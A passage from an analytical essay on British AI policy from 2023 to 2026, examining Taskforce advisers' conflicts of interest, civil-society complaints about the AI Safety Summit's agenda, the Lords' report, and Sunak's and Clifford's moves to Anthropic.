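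The Taskforce's membership gives little support to the claim that effective altruists dominated it. Three of the seven advisory board members worked in national security and one was a family doctor. The investigation documents a personal tie to the movement for only one board member, Christiano. Krueger had left his role by February 2024. This count may understate Christiano's influence, since a security official who knew little about alignment would probably have deferred to him on the subject. But neither Christiano nor Krueger can have started Sunak's turn towards safety through his work for the Taskforce, because the government did not name the board until September, three days after it published the summit's objectives.

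The charge would be stronger if it focused on the years before 2023, when funders within the movement supported research on AI alignment and few others were interested. Any government that wanted specialists in 2023 would have hired some of the people those funders had paid. This makes a deliberate takeover less likely, but it also means that the movement may have influenced British policy by deciding years earlier which questions would have experts.

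Christiano also had a more ordinary conflict. He had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, and the Taskforce he advised chose the center's evaluations team, ARC Evals, as a partner. That conflict would have needed managing whatever he believed about extinction. In their first progress report, the Taskforce's leaders promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts. Byline Times asked the department how it applied the policy and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but got no reply. The department's silence doesn't show that anyone did wrong, though a short public list of the decisions each adviser would stay out of could have settled the matter.

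### Present harms and the people who suffer them

Two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts published an open letter to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. They objected to the choice of guests, which they said marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, as much as to the choice of risks. They were worried about problems that already existed, such as employers sacking people on the advice of an algorithm and lenders judging people by their postcode.

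The closure of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board in September 2023 seemed to support the complaint that the agenda was too narrow. The Record reported that the board's eight experts had concentrated on everyday uses of AI, at a time when British public bodies were using it to predict welfare fraud and analyse convictions for sexual crimes. The government changed the board's web page without alerting people who had subscribed to updates. A former member said that the board had kept minutes and that its members had come through the standard public appointments process, unlike the informal advisers who replaced them.

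However, ministers had lost interest in the centre well before 2023. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the centre was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The centre had developed a standard for public bodies to record the algorithms they used in decisions about people. According to the former board member, central government made little use of it and ministers did not promote it in the March white paper. At that time, ministers were still presenting AI mainly as a source of growth, so fear of extinction can't explain the neglect, although it may have made it easier to continue.

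Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, thought Hogarth's focus on artificial general intelligence was misleading. He told The Record that even people who accepted the idea had to decide "what pragmatically" to do about it now. Hogarth could have answered that testing current models was a practical step. Lawrence's objection is stronger against the essay Hogarth wrote in April than against the tests Hogarth organised as taskforce chair.

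Emran Mian, the DSIT official who appeared with Clifford before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gave the government's main defence. He agreed with Dawn Butler's suggestion that some organisations had felt left out, but thought reporters had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups concerned with present risks and companies concerned with existential ones. His department had talked with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK, and had published a list of the civil society groups at the summit. Clifford added that the organisers treated misinformation, electoral interference and bias as safety problems, and that one of the demonstrations covered bias.

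This answers the claim that the summit ignored present harms, but is a weaker answer to the complaint about who took part. The three bodies Mian named represent scholars and technology companies, not benefit claimants or warehouse workers. Watching a demonstration of bias is also different from hearing from people who have experienced it.

Mian also defended the use of outside experts. "Some of the technical expertise exists elsewhere," he told MPs, and his department had worried about whether it could attract enough. He was right about the shortage, and most people who could build or test the best models had learned how at the companies or in the small organisations around them. The government therefore had good reason to hire them to run tests, but less reason to rely on them when deciding which harms mattered most, because a trade union or a disability charity may know as much about that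 as an engineer.

The complaint that the agenda was too narrow has fitted AISI better since February 2025 than it fitted the summit. Labour ministers renamed the institute that month and stressed that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). In 2023 Clifford had cited the institute's work on bias as evidence against the complaint.

### The House of Lords and the government's reply

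Stowell's committee published its report on large language models in February 2024. The peers thought AI was very unlikely to threaten humanity's existence within the next decade, and they wanted ministers to keep monitoring the risk without letting it displace more immediate work. They thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety. They also warned of regulatory capture and asked for more openness about conflicts of interest in prominent AI posts, though they accepted that some conflicts were unavoidable if the government wanted help from business.

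A government witness had admitted something similar to a parliamentary committee after the summit. "A lot of the dialogue coming from us has been about safety," the witness said, according to a transcript on the UK Parliament website, and attributed this to the work on the summit and the institute. The witness wished ministers would talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". That would have pleased the peers who called the agenda narrow, since they wanted Britain to make more of AI's opportunities. It offered nothing to the campaigners, who also called the agenda narrow but wanted protection from AI at work and in public services.

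The government's formal reply did not satisfy Stowell. In May 2024 she wrote to Michelle Donelan that competition between AI companies should be "an explicit policy objective", because a few firms might come to control the market and have too much say in the rules. She was angrier about copyright. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to Large Language Models report* (2024) quotes her as calling the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She thought that by refusing to take sides, ministers had in effect endorsed what technology companies were doing.

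Many people suspect that large companies talk about catastrophe to get safety rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Britain passed no such rules in 2023. Stowell's letter suggests that the companies benefited instead from ministers leaving them largely alone. The companies didn't need anyone to exaggerate the risk of extinction for that, since Donelan had already promised in March to avoid new legislation.

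### Sunak's post at Anthropic

In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted the new jobs of former ministers, considered Sunak's plan to become a senior adviser to Anthropic. He described the part-time role as similar to working in an internal think tank. He would give his fee to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) barred Sunak, for two years after he left office, from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, initiating contact with it on the company's behalf or advising on bids for government contracts. It also limited his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. These limits ended in July 2026, but he is still barred from using privileged information, with no end date.

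The committee called Sunak the "driving force" behind the summit and acknowledged that some of his policies "could be seen as beneficial" to a company like Anthropic, but concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and Sunak said the company had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition.

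ACOBA drew its evidence largely from Sunak, the company and the Cabinet Office, so its conclusion depends on what they disclosed. ACOBA also considered a narrow question. It described Sunak's dealings with Anthropic as "limited" because he had met the company only once outside large events, at the roundtable on 24 May 2023. Sunak later said this meeting persuaded him to call the summit, so the company could have influenced him a great deal that evening without offering him anything.

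### Clifford's move and the questions from MPs

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford planned to join Anthropic. He meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, which funds research in AI and other fields. McDonald later told MPs that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

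The arrangement collapsed within days of its announcement on 2 September. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Two days later, Clifford decided to resign, explaining that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Stan, in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), noted that *The Guardian* had said pressure from senior MPs forced him out, and thought the facts fitted either version. Since he had intended to keep both posts, the criticism almost certainly hastened his departure.

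Another committee chair, Liam Byrne, sent six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had disclosed his plans, how the department had judged the risks, and whether the government would review its rules on moves from senior policy posts to large technology companies. He also wanted the department to publish its risk assessment.

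McDonald addressed some of this in his reply to Onwurah on 18 September, which summarised the August assessment but did not reproduce it. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while Clifford remained interim chair, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald was confident in these measures, but he had also asked officials to consider how the department could handle conflicts better.

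Clifford's new job is to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported him as saying that decisions about AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told Dnews that inside knowledge of AI policy would give a company a huge advantage. openDemocracy objected that British start-ups would now be competing against a man who was supposed to champion them. Both criticisms apply mainly to Clifford's work for Labour, which was more recent and covered British industry. By September 2026 most of what he had learned about AI models in 2023 was probably out of date, but his contacts were still current.

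Jobs like these also raise fair questions about how people acted before they took them. An adviser who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently years before anyone makes him an offer, and outsiders can't know what he hopes for. Even if he never favours the company, people may trust public decisions less when those who made them later work for the companies that benefited.

A job that someone took in 2025 or 2026 is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2023. Anthropic presents itself as especially concerned with safety, so it could attract a man who sincerely feared advanced AI as well as one who had courted the AI companies for his own advantage. In October 2026 Liam Booth-Smith, once Sunak's chief of staff, told MPs on Anthropic's behalf that AI could help people create biological or chemical weapons, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Sunak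 had given the same warning three years earlier. Booth-Smith may have adopted his employer's view or chosen an employer who shared his own. To tell which, we would need records from 2023, such as private messages about future work or notes of what each man advised.
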